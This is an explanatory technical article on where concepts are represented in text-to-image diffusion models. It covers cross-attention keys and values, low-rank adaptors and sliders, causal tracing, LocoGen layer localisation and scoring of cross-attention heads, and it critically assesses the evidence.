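# Where semantic meaning lives in text-to-image models: cross-attention subspaces and low-rank directions for control

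## How does a text-to-image model use the words of a prompt?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most leading models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image remains. The prompt is the user's main control, but it is imprecise. For instance, adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape as well as its colour.

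Since about 2022, researchers have looked inside text-to-image models for the parts that govern a single concept, such as an artist's style, a person's age or a kind of object. If each concept had its own part, a user could strengthen or weaken the concept, or a developer could remove it, without changing the rest of the picture. Localisation is the claim that a concept can be traced to a small part of the network or controlled from there. Much of the evidence for and against it concerns cross-attention, the mechanism through which the words influence the picture, and low-rank adaptors, which are small additions to the network's weights.

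### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model splits a prompt such as "a photo of an old man" into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a text encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Together these vectors form the text embedding. The encoder is usually a network already trained for another purpose. The first Stable Diffusion models, released in 2022, used the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. *Lens* (2026), a text-to-image model, takes its text features from GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "man" can carry some of the meaning of "old", and blanking the vector for "old" may not remove age from the embedding.

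The denoising network generates the image. It could work on pixels directly, but that takes a lot of computation, so *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a compressed version of the image. A separate encoder shrinks a picture to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. With a shrinking factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. To generate the old man, the model fills such a grid with random noise determined by a number called the seed. At each step, the network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the text embedding, and predicts the noise. The sampling procedure removes part of the predicted noise and repeats. After the last step, the decoder produces the picture.

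Training runs the other way. Developers take a captioned image, encode it as a latent $z_0$, mix in random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t \epsilon$, where $t$ sets how much noise there is, and train the network to recover the noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $c$ is the text embedding of the caption. The loss has no separate terms for age, style or objects. The caption only helps the network predict the noise, so any neat arrangement of concepts inside the network is a by-product of training.

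Many newer models instead predict a velocity along a straight path between image and noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, shows that this loss can be rewritten as noise prediction with a different weight on each noise level. An editing method stated in terms of $\epsilon_\theta$ therefore translates naturally to such models, though whether it works as well there needs to be tested.

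One more ingredient makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, randomly dropped the condition (a class label in their experiments) during training, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. When generating, they computed both predictions and exaggerated the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

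The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the missing condition, which in a text-to-image model is an empty prompt, and $w$ is the guidance strength. Suppose that for one number in the latent the prediction is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. With $w = 2$, the guided prediction is $3 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.2 = 1.1$, which is the prediction without the prompt plus three times the 0.3 difference the prompt makes. Ho and Salimans found that guidance raises the quality of individual samples but reduces the variety among them. Several methods for training a direction for one attribute use the same subtraction, but with "old" and "young" as the two prompts instead of a prompt and an empty one.

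### Keys and values

In Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL the denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Cross-attention layers sit at several depths of the U-Net, and each has its own weights. In such a layer every image position produces a query $q = W_Q\,\varphi$ from its current features $\varphi$. Every text token produces a key $k = W_K c_i$ and a value $v = W_V c_i$ from its text vector $c_i$. Stacking queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices gives the formula

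$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each image position matches each token. The softmax turns one position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Those weights form the attention map, and the output at each position is the average of the values under those weights.

A toy case shows the division of labour. Take one image position and two tokens, "old" and "man". Let queries and keys be single numbers, so that $\sqrt{d} = 1$, and let each value have two numbers, the first for "person" and the second for "wrinkles". The query is 1, the key of "old" is 1.1 and the key of "man" is 0. Since $e^{1.1} \approx 3$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the value of "old" is (0, 4) and the value of "man" is (4, 0), the position receives $0.75 \times (0, 4) +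 0.25 \times (4, 0) = (1, 3)$. The other two rows each change one thing:

| Change | Weight on "old" | Weight on "man" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 | (1, 3) |
| Key of "old" lowered from 1.1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (2, 2) |
| Value of "old" reversed to (0, −4) | 0.75 | 0.25 | (1, −3) |

A token's key determines how much weight a position gives it, and its value determines what it contributes to the output. Changing a key to lower the weight on "old" also raises the weight on "man", because the weights must add up to 1, and the first number of the output doubles. Reversing the value of "old" does not change the contribution of "man".

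Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, separated the roles of the attention maps and the values in Google's Imagen model. They generated a picture of a lemon cake and saved its attention maps. Then they changed the prompt to other kinds of cake and generated new pictures using the saved maps and the new values. These pictures kept the composition of the original. When the researchers reused only the seed and let the model compute new maps, the structure changed completely. They could also make a "fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy by multiplying the map of that single word, "fluffy", by a number between −2 and 2.

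In one experiment, "car" replaced "bicycle" in the prompt, but the original prompt's attention maps were imposed at every step. The model still drew a bicycle, even though the values now came from "car". Imposing the maps only during the early steps, when the composition forms, left enough freedom for a car to appear. So the maps carry much of an object's shape, and the rule that keys determine where things appear and values determine what appears is only roughly right.

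In a U-Net model, the keys and values for a given prompt depend only on the text embedding and on $W_K$ and $W_V$, so they are the same at every denoising step and for every image position. Only the queries change as the picture forms. Editing $W_K$ or $W_V$ therefore changes only how the text enters the layer, and the change applies throughout the generation. Each layer also runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, with separate queries, keys and values, and a final matrix mixes their outputs. A concept might then be represented in only a few of a layer's heads.

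Newer models have mostly replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. According to *TIDE* (2026), most current state-of-the-art models put text and image tokens into one sequence, where each token can attend to all the others. With this joint attention, the text vectors no longer stay fixed while the model generates the image.

### Directions and low-rank weight changes

Every vector in such a network is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector $u$ in that space such that moving from $x$ to $x + \alpha u$ changes one attribute, and a larger $\alpha$ changes it more. In the toy case, the direction (0, 1) adds wrinkles. A subspace is the set of all combinations $\alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots$ of a few directions. For example, a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space. A style that needs five directions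 occupies a five-dimensional subspace.

A change to a weight matrix can be a direction too, in the space of weights. What makes some of these changes simple is their rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output: a matrix of rank 1 sends every input to some multiple of a single vector. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, built a training method on this. They froze a pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trained only an addition, the product of a tall thin matrix $B$ and a short wide matrix $A$. The form now common for image models is

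$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale. (Hu and colleagues scaled the addition by $\alpha/r$, with $r$ the rank.) For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, full training adjusts a million numbers, and an adaptor of rank 4 adjusts 8,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Hu and colleagues worked on language models, and reported that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, where the full rank was as high as 12,288. That result made low-rank changes attractive for images, but it does not follow that a visual attribute has a low rank as well.

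The smallest example has two dimensions. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, which returns every input as it is, and let $B = (0, 1)^\top$ and $A = (1, 0)$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \alpha & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 0) becomes (1, α). The input (0, 1) stays (0, 1), because multiplying it by $A$ gives zero. So $A$ determines which inputs move, $B$ determines the direction and $\alpha$ determines how far. A negative $\alpha$ moves the same inputs in the opposite direction. This is the algebra behind a slider, a direction whose strength the user chooses when generating an image. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained adaptors of this kind for attributes such as age.

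The example also shows how an edit can go wrong. Suppose the input for "person" is (1, 0) and the input for an unrelated word is (0.3, 1). The product of the second input with $A$ is 0.3, so the edit moves it to (0.3, 1 + 0.3α) and changes pictures it should not affect. This unwanted change is called interference. Some overlap is hard to avoid with real text vectors because related words have related vectors.

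Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the shift in the matrix's output, but not necessarily the change in the picture. If the adaptor is on $W_K$, the shift passes through a softmax. If two tokens start with equal weight and the query is fixed at 1, raising one key by 1, 2 or 3 increases its weight from 0.5 to 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95, so each further unit has less effect. If the adaptor is on $W_V$, the layer's output shifts in proportion to $\alpha$, but later layers are nonlinear, and each denoising step starts from a latent that earlier steps have already changed. A slider may have little effect up to some strength and then change the picture abruptly.

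### How researchers measure an edit

Papers in this area often use three automatic measures. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) measures how well an image matches a text by taking the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two, setting negative values to zero and multiplying the rest by 2.5. Papers on image generation often seem to report the cosine times 100 instead, which puts a good match near 30. LPIPS, introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing their features inside an image-recognition network, with weights fitted to human judgements. Identical images score 0. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares the statistics of a set of generated images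 with those of real ones. A lower FID means more realistic images.

LPIPS, CLIP score and FID are each easy to misread alone. An edit that changes nothing has a perfect LPIPS of 0. A model can also keep its realism and its match with captions while producing different pictures. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), removing the styles of 100 artists from Stable Diffusion only slightly changed the CLIP score on ordinary captions, from 31.32 to 30.08, and FID, from 14.49 to 15.09. Yet the LPIPS distance between the original and edited models' pictures was 0.30, six times the distance after removing one artist's style.

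### What it means for a concept to live somewhere

When people say that a concept "lives" in a layer, they may mean that the layer stores it, that we can read it from the layer, or that we can control it through the layer. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

The strongest claim is that a concept is stored in certain weights, meaning that they hold information the model needs to draw it. To support this claim, a researcher has to damage or replace those weights and then fail to bring the concept back by any other route, such as a different wording. The claim that a concept can be read out is weaker. It means that somebody can detect the concept from the numbers at some point in the network, with a simple classifier or by looking. For example, Hertz and colleagues plotted attention maps and found that the pixels of a bear attend to the word "bear". But a detectable concept may have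 no effect on what the later layers do.

Control means that a change at that place changes the concept in the picture. Most editing experiments test this. In the toy case, reversing the value of "old" removes the wrinkles, but the pair of numbers (0, 4) contains nothing about how to draw a wrinkle. That knowledge could be in later layers, which respond to the value. The literature often treats the two claims as one. In *Unified Concept Editing*, for example, Gandikota and colleagues describe model editing as locating the knowledge in a model and then targeting it. A successful edit shows that the concept can be controlled from the place that was edited. Finding out whether other places would work equally well requires a comparison across layers.

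## Which layers of the model carry a concept?

To compare the layers of text-to-image models, some researchers looked at where in the image the model attends to each word. Others measured which weights change in training, repaired a damaged model one layer at a time, or gave a few layers a different prompt from the rest. They reached different conclusions about how much cross-attention matters. The experiments used U-Net models, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion, so the layer numbers do not apply to newer models with joint attention.

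### Attention maps

Every head of every cross-attention layer produces its own attention maps at each denoising step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these maps into one heat map per word for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges each map to the size of the image and adds them all up:

$$D_k(x, y) = \sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} F_{t,l,h,k}(x, y)$$

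Here $F_{t,l,h,k}$ is the enlarged map for word $k$ at step $t$, in layer $l$ and head $h$. Tang and colleagues turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only the pixels where $D_k$ was at least a fixed fraction of its highest value.

They tested the maps on 200 generated pictures. Half of the prompts came from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. In the other half, they swapped nouns at random, which produced unlikely scenes. Two annotators traced the objects by hand. Each map's score was the area it shared with the traced object, divided by the total area the two covered. With a cut-off of 0.4, the maps scored 60.7% on ordinary prompts and 58.3% on swapped ones. Marking the whole picture as the object scored 21.1% and 19.3%, while CLIPSeg, a network trained to outline objects, scored 71.6% and 70.9%.

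For other kinds of word, three raters per map judged how well the highlighted area reflected the word. They rated maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" on a five-point scale, and maps for adverbs and numerals closer to "fair". The maps were also somewhat related to the model's errors. When prompts named two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew both in 52% of cases, compared with 61% for two unlike things. The two words' maps overlapped about twice as much for the similar pairs.

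DAAM shows fairly well where the object named by a word appears in the image. Its outlines became less accurate when Tang and colleagues left out some layers or denoising steps, so it does not single out a few layers.

A map shows only which positions read from a word, not what the model draws there. In the toy case of "old" and "man", the weight on "old" would still be 0.75 if its value were (0, 0), but the word would contribute nothing. In the real model, Tang and colleagues generated a picture of a rusty shovel in a clean shed and found that the map for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel. When they changed the adjective to "metallic" or "wooden" and held all the attention maps constant, the shed became grey or wooden along with the shovel.

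### Weights that change in training

If a concept depended mainly on certain layers, teaching the model a new concept might change those layers most. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, measured this in Stable Diffusion. One of their concepts was the moongate, a circular gate that the original model drew badly. They trained all the weights of the U-Net on pictures of moongates and computed the relative change in each layer:

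$$\Delta_l = \frac{\lVert \theta'_l - \theta_l \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l \rVert}$$

where $\theta_l$ and $\theta'_l$ are the layer's weights before and after training. They then averaged the changes over three groups: cross-attention layers, self-attention layers and everything else. The average was clearly highest for cross-attention, which has only 5% of the parameters. Other concepts gave a similar picture.

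Kumari and colleagues used this finding to design Custom Diffusion, which trains only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. For a personal object, such as a particular dog, it also trains the vector of a new token. Its pictures matched the prompts as well as those made by training the whole U-Net (CLIP similarity of 0.795 for both) and resembled the training images slightly more (0.775 against 0.748). People comparing pairs of pictures preferred those from Custom Diffusion about 55% of the time for matching the prompt and 54% for resembling the object. These margins are small, but they show that training the key and value matrices was enough to teach the model these concepts.

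The learned changes were also close to low-rank. Kumari and colleagues subtracted the old key and value matrices from the new ones and found that the singular values of the difference, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, fell steeply. Keeping only enough directions to make up 60% of the sum of the singular values reduced storage fivefold and hardly affected the results. But the results got worse when they imposed a low rank during training, so training may not find an equally good low-rank change even when the finished change compresses well.

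The successful training of so few weights is better evidence than the comparison of $\Delta_l$, which measures change relative to the initial size of the weights. A layer whose weights have norm 10 and move by 1 changes by 10%, while a layer whose weights have norm 100 and move by 5 changes by only 5%, although its weights moved five times as far. The third group also combined different components, including convolutions, normalisation and feed-forward layers (small networks that process each position separately), so its average could be low even if a few layers changed a lot.

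The task matters too. Kumari and colleagues trained the model to link a new phrase to new pictures, and the key and value matrices are the only U-Net weights that take the text as input. Turning sketches into photographs requires no new words, so training for it might well change other layers most.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Causal tracing tests whether a layer can bring a concept back after damage to the prompt. Earlier research had used it on language models and traced facts to a few neighbouring layers. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the procedure is:

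1. Generate the picture normally and save each layer's activations, the numbers it outputs, at every denoising step.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" and generate again. The picture no longer follows the prompt.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but replace the activations of one layer with the saved ones at every step.
4. Measure the CLIP score between the new picture and the original prompt. If the score is high enough, the layer counts as causal for style.

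To set the CLIP score threshold, the researchers first had people look at restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute and mark those that matched the prompt. They then found the layers that worked for all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP scores, and took the lowest average as the threshold. This rule is generous because it accepts every layer that scores at least as high as the weakest one people accepted. The researchers then applied it to 1,344 prompts covering objects, styles, colours and actions.

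The U-Net has 70 layers, including 16 cross-attention layers. Causal layers appeared throughout the network, with more in the second half, where the network enlarges the grid again. Their positions differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for the other three attributes. One of the causal layers for objects was a ResNet block (a pair of convolutions with a shortcut around them), and one for colour was a feed-forward layer. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, which surprised the researchers. The one in the middle of the network was an exception, but only for actions.

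In a further test, Basu and colleagues replaced the whole text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. In the examples they show, restoring a ResNet block in the first half of the U-Net still brought back the right object. By that point, the image features contained enough information about the object for the rest of the network to generate it without the prompt.

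In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer was causal for all four attributes, and only at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). CLIP's encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward layer. The researchers found the same result in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

They then developed DiffQuickFix, a closed-form edit that changes this layer's output matrix in under a second, so that the name of a style or character produces the output of another phrase. After an edit to R2-D2, for instance, the model drew generic robots. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers hardly changed the pictures, which supports the claim that control within this encoder is concentrated in one layer.

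Removing a style by editing a layer does not show that the layer stores the style. After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, misspellings of his name and descriptions such as "Dutch artist with one ear" mostly failed to restore it, but the prompt "Starry Night painting", which shares no token with "Van Gogh", did restore it. The researchers noted that the concept remains in the U-Net and that a carefully optimised prompt might still reach it.

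### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Only some models have a single causal layer in the text encoder. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated causal tracing on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which combines two CLIP encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5 as its encoder. They found no such layer in either. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and none in DeepFloyd's was strongly causal. They suggested that a single causal layer appears only when a model relies on one CLIP encoder, but this is still a guess because so few models have been tested.

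LocoGen is another method for finding which layers control an attribute. Normally, all cross-attention layers receive the same text embedding. LocoGen gives a few neighbouring layers the embedding of a second prompt that lacks the attribute, without changing the model's weights. For example, two layers might receive "a painting" while the other 14 still receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture loses the style, those two layers control it.

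A group of $m$ consecutive layers can occupy $M - m + 1$ positions in a model with $M$ cross-attention layers. For styles and objects, the researchers picked the position where the images had the lowest average CLIP score with the original prompt. For facts, they used a second prompt with the updated answer, such as "Prince Charles" for "British monarch", and picked the position with the highest score for that answer. They then looked for the smallest $m$ that brought the score past a threshold. For Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, including more than two layers barely lowered the score further.

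The positions they found were:

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 layers from layer 8 | 2 layers from layer 6 | 2 layers from layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 2 or 3 layers from layer 8 | 3 layers from layer 8 | 3 layers from layer 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 3 layers from layer 45 | 5 layers from layer 15 | 3 or 5 layers from layer 45 |

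The table gives two numbers where Basu and colleagues report inconsistent ones. For facts in SDXL, they give three layers in the main text but five in a figure caption, and in an appendix they set five for the whole model. The difference hardly matters for the main finding, since even five layers are only 7% of SDXL's 70. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, though, two layers are an eighth of the total, so control there is less concentrated than it seems from the layer count alone.

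OpenJourney, a model fine-tuned on images generated by Midjourney, had the same control positions as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues took this as a sign that the positions depend more on the architecture than on the training data. But OpenJourney may have kept the positions from the trained weights it started with. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net but different control positions for objects and facts. The researchers suggested that its different text encoder might be the reason.

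DeepFloyd did not fit the pattern because its control positions depended on the prompt. The British monarch was controllable from layer 6 and the president of the United States from layer 12, although both prompts concern facts. Van Gogh's style was controllable from layer 12 and Monet's from layer 16, so a developer would have to search for the right layers separately for each painter.

### Why the two methods disagree

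According to causal tracing, cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly do not matter, but LocoGen reports that two of them control an artist's style in the closely related version 1.5. Both results can be right, as a small example shows.

Suppose a U-Net has four cross-attention layers, A to D, which add 1, 3, 3 and 1 units of Van Gogh's style to the image features. The style is visible in the picture if the total is at least 4.

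| Experiment | A | B | C | D | Total | Style visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | yes |
| "Van Gogh" replaced by noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Noise, but B restored | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | no |
| Noise, but all features after C restored | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | yes |
| Normal run, but B and C receive "a painting" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no |

Restoring A, B, C or D alone does not bring the style back, so causal tracing classes all four as non-causal. Yet changing the prompt for B and C removes the style. Causal tracing tests whether one layer is enough to restore an attribute when the text reaching all the others is damaged, while LocoGen tests whether the attribute survives when only a few layers lose the relevant text. If several layers contribute to the style, restoring one may not be enough to bring it back, even if changing the prompt for two is enough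 to remove it.

Causal tracing measures what causal analysis calls an indirect effect, which is how much of the prompt's influence on the picture can pass through one layer. Basu and colleagues describe LocoGen as measuring a direct effect, because it changes what a layer receives and compares the resulting pictures. The word "direct" is a little loose, since the change still passes through every later layer before it reaches the picture.

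The fourth row of the table suggests why ResNet blocks did so well in causal tracing. A ResNet block's output includes whatever earlier layers have added, because that arrives through the block's shortcut, whereas a cross-attention layer's own output contains only what that layer took from the text. The saved activations also come from a run whose latent, after the first steps, already contains a rough version of the right picture. Copying them may restore an object because they contain a rough version of it, and not because the layer's weights store how to generate it. The test with noise in all later cross-attention layers fits this explanation.

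LocoGen finds layers where the text strongly influences the style, but it does not locate a store of that style either. It leaves every weight unchanged, and the model produces Van Gogh's style again as soon as all layers receive the original prompt.

The editing results are also evidence against assuming that a concept is stored wherever an edit can control it. DiffQuickFix changes only the text encoder, while LocoEdit, a closed-form edit of the layers that LocoGen finds, changes only the U-Net. When Basu and colleagues compared them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods removed styles from the pictures about equally well. The text encoder and the U-Net cannot both be the only place a style is stored, so removing a style by editing one of them does not show that it is stored only there.

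### How reliable are the layer results?

LocoGen searches only groups of neighbouring layers. SDXL has 68 groups of three neighbouring layers, but 54,740 ways to choose any three of its 70 layers. The restriction makes the search practical, but it can lead to an overestimate of how many layers are needed. If layers A to D in the example added 3, 1, 1 and 3 units instead, replacing the prompt in any two neighbours would leave at least 4 units, and the style would survive. The search would therefore give three layers as the minimum, even though replacing the prompt in only A and D would leave 2 units and remove the style. The layers in the table are sufficient for control, at least by the researchers' measure, but they may not be the smallest possible set. Basu and colleagues also limited the search over $m$. They found two layers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and, in the other models, tried only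 values near the same fraction of the total number of layers.

The use of CLIP scores is another weakness. For a style, the researchers looked for the lowest match with a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". The score drops when the brushstrokes disappear, but also when the house does, so a layer that ruins the picture could be mistaken for one that controls the style.

Basu and colleagues checked for this with a human study. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, SDXL and OpenJourney, and rated how much the attribute had changed, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (as much as possible). The researchers report that LocoGen worked in 92.58% of cases, but this figure counts every rating above 1. A stricter reading gives a more mixed picture:

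| Attribute | Rated 2 or more | Rated 4 or more | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90% | 38% | 14% |
| Objects | 92% | 62% | 39% |
| Facts | 100% | 87% | 59% |

The results for facts are strong. For a painter's style, raters nearly always saw some reduction but seldom a complete one, so changing two or three layers seems to weaken a style much more reliably than it removes it. The raters judged only the attribute, so the study does not measure whether the rest of the picture stayed the same.

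Basu and colleagues number layers in two ways, so it is not entirely clear which layer to edit when they refer to "layer 8". One appendix lists the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately, from 0 to 31, where number 8 is the key matrix of the fifth cross-attention layer, in the first half of the U-Net. Elsewhere they count 16 layers and describe a group of nine that runs from layer 8 to the end, which would put layer 8 just after the middle.

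The experiments also tested a narrow range of attributes. The human study used three painters, three objects (a cat and the cartoon characters Snoopy and Nemo) and two facts about heads of state. Causal tracing covered colours and actions too, but Basu and colleagues left out the number of objects, because Stable Diffusion often got it wrong even without any damage, and set viewpoint aside in their main analysis. None of these experiments tested a person's age, which is one of the attributes Gandikota and colleagues trained sliders for. Age varies by degree, and replacing "Van Gogh" with "a painting" in a few layers gives little indication of whether those layers could make a face look ten years older without changing whose face it is.

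## Within a layer, do particular heads, neurons or subspaces carry a concept?

LocoGen found groups of two or three layers that control an artist's style in Stable Diffusion. But each cross-attention layer in version 1 has eight heads, and their keys and values contain hundreds of numbers. So researchers have looked for concepts in single heads, single neurons (individual numbers inside a layer) and directions that combine many neurons.

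### Scoring heads with concept words

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the help of GPT-4o, they listed 34 visual concepts, such as colour, material and animals, and ten words for each. The words for material include "wood", "metal" and "glass". They then generated 2,100 images from varied prompts and, at each of the 50 denoising steps, did the following for every head:

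1. Pick one random word per concept and encode it with the text encoder.
2. Multiply the word vectors by the head's key matrix to get a key for each concept.
3. Using the queries of the image being generated, compute how much weight each position would give to each key, and average over positions.
4. Give one point to the concept with the highest average.

The concept words only show which kind of word the head's queries match best. They are not in the prompt and do not affect the picture.

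A concept's head relevance vector lists the points the concept received from each head. Park and colleagues rescaled each vector so that its 128 entries, one per head, average 1. An entry of 3 for material means that material won at that head three times as often as at the average head.

They counted points instead of adding up the attention weights because some heads produce much larger raw scores than others, which makes their softmax weights more extreme. The largest average score was 8.1 times the smallest. Suppose one head gives colour, material and animals weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. Adding up weights would make the first head count more than twice as much for colour. With points, both count the same, so a head where colour always has the largest weight by a small margin looks as relevant as one where the margin is large.

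The scores use only queries and keys, not values, so Park and colleagues also had to change the heads and look at the resulting images.

### Weakening heads in order

In their ordered weakening test, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention maps of the prompt's words by −2, adding one head at a time. They started with the heads most relevant to a concept, then repeated the test starting with the least relevant. If the vector ranks the heads correctly, the concept should disappear much sooner when the most relevant heads are weakened first.

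This "weakening" reverses the head's effect. In the toy case of "old" and "man", a weight of 0.75 on "old" would become −1.5, so the head would steer the image away from wrinkles instead of just adding fewer of them.

In one example, copper disappeared from an object after the researchers weakened the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, it stayed visible until they had weakened 71. In SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they started with the most relevant, and after 711 when they started with the least relevant. CLIP scores followed the same pattern across nine concepts. For five of these concepts, the test words were not among the words used to build the vectors (copper, for example, is not one of the ten material words), so the vectors capture more than a few specific words.

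For six concepts, Park and colleagues also compared their ordering with three random ones. They measured the area between the two CLIP-score curves, which is larger when the order matters more:

| Concept | Ordered by relevance | Mean of three random orders | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 0.27 | 4.29 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | 1.96 | 8.38 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −0.50 | 2.20 |
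| Animals | 8.13 | 0.10 | 3.02 |
| Colour | 7.33 | 0.04 | 5.33 |
| Material | 6.63 | 1.86 | 5.85 |

The spread of the random orders is a better comparison than their mean. Reversing an order flips the sign of its area, so random orders should average about zero whatever the heads do. The relevance order is far outside the spread for geometric patterns and image style, but for material, one of only three random orders came close to it.

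The heads that matter for a concept seem to stay the same throughout generation. When Park and colleagues computed separate vectors for every denoising step, the vectors clustered by concept rather than by step.

### Using the head scores

Because the average entry is 1, a head relevance vector can serve as a set of multipliers. To strengthen a concept, Park and colleagues multiply a word's attention map in each head by that head's entry. If the user also names an unwanted concept, the multipliers are twice the wanted concept's vector minus the unwanted concept's vector. For example, if colour is wanted and plants are unwanted, a head with entries of 3 for colour and 1 for plants gets a multiplier of 5, while a head with 0.5 and 2 gets −1.

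This helps with ambiguous words. Stable Diffusion may draw the plant when "lavender" clearly means the colour, or fruit when "Apple" means the company. On ten prompts that the model often got wrong, with ten seeds each, human raters judged 63.0% of pictures to be misinterpreted without the method and 15.9% with it. The user has to specify the intended meaning.

For attribute editing, Park and colleagues added the multipliers to Hertz and colleagues' Prompt-to-Prompt method. The edited images' CLIP similarity to the new prompt was 0.342 for image styles, versus 0.329 for the best competing method, and 0.335 for weather, versus 0.305. Human raters chose these edits more than twice as often as those of the next best method.

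The gain was smaller for neglected objects, where a prompt names two animals but the model draws only one. An existing method, Attend-and-Excite, adjusts the latent during generation so that each named object receives attention. It raised the CLIP score of the less well-matched animal from 0.161 to 0.202, and adding the head multipliers raised it to 0.208.

These improvements are useful, but the weakening test is stronger evidence of where concepts are. Changing a word's influence in many heads might help even if some were the wrong heads. Assigning the same multipliers to random heads would show how much the choice of heads matters.

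### Attention maps from selected heads

DAAM, the heat-map method of Tang and colleagues, combines the maps of all heads. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, averaged only the heads most relevant to animals. They generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from prompts such as "photo of a monkey" and compared the maps with outlines drawn by a segmentation network. They scored the overlap as Tang and colleagues had, at three cut-offs:

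| Heads averaged | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9% | 75.4% | 62.6% |
| 20 most relevant | 74.4% | 70.0% | 53.9% |
| 30 most relevant | 77.0% | 77.7% | 67.9% |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7% | 74.1% | 63.2% |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5% | 61.7% | 46.5% |

The advantage over DAAM is small and depends on the number of heads. With 20 heads, the maps were worse than DAAM's at every cut-off. The researchers also chose 30 heads using the same animal benchmark, which may exaggerate the advantage. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is clearer, but relevance is a matter of degree, since even the least relevant heads' maps overlapped substantially with the animals.

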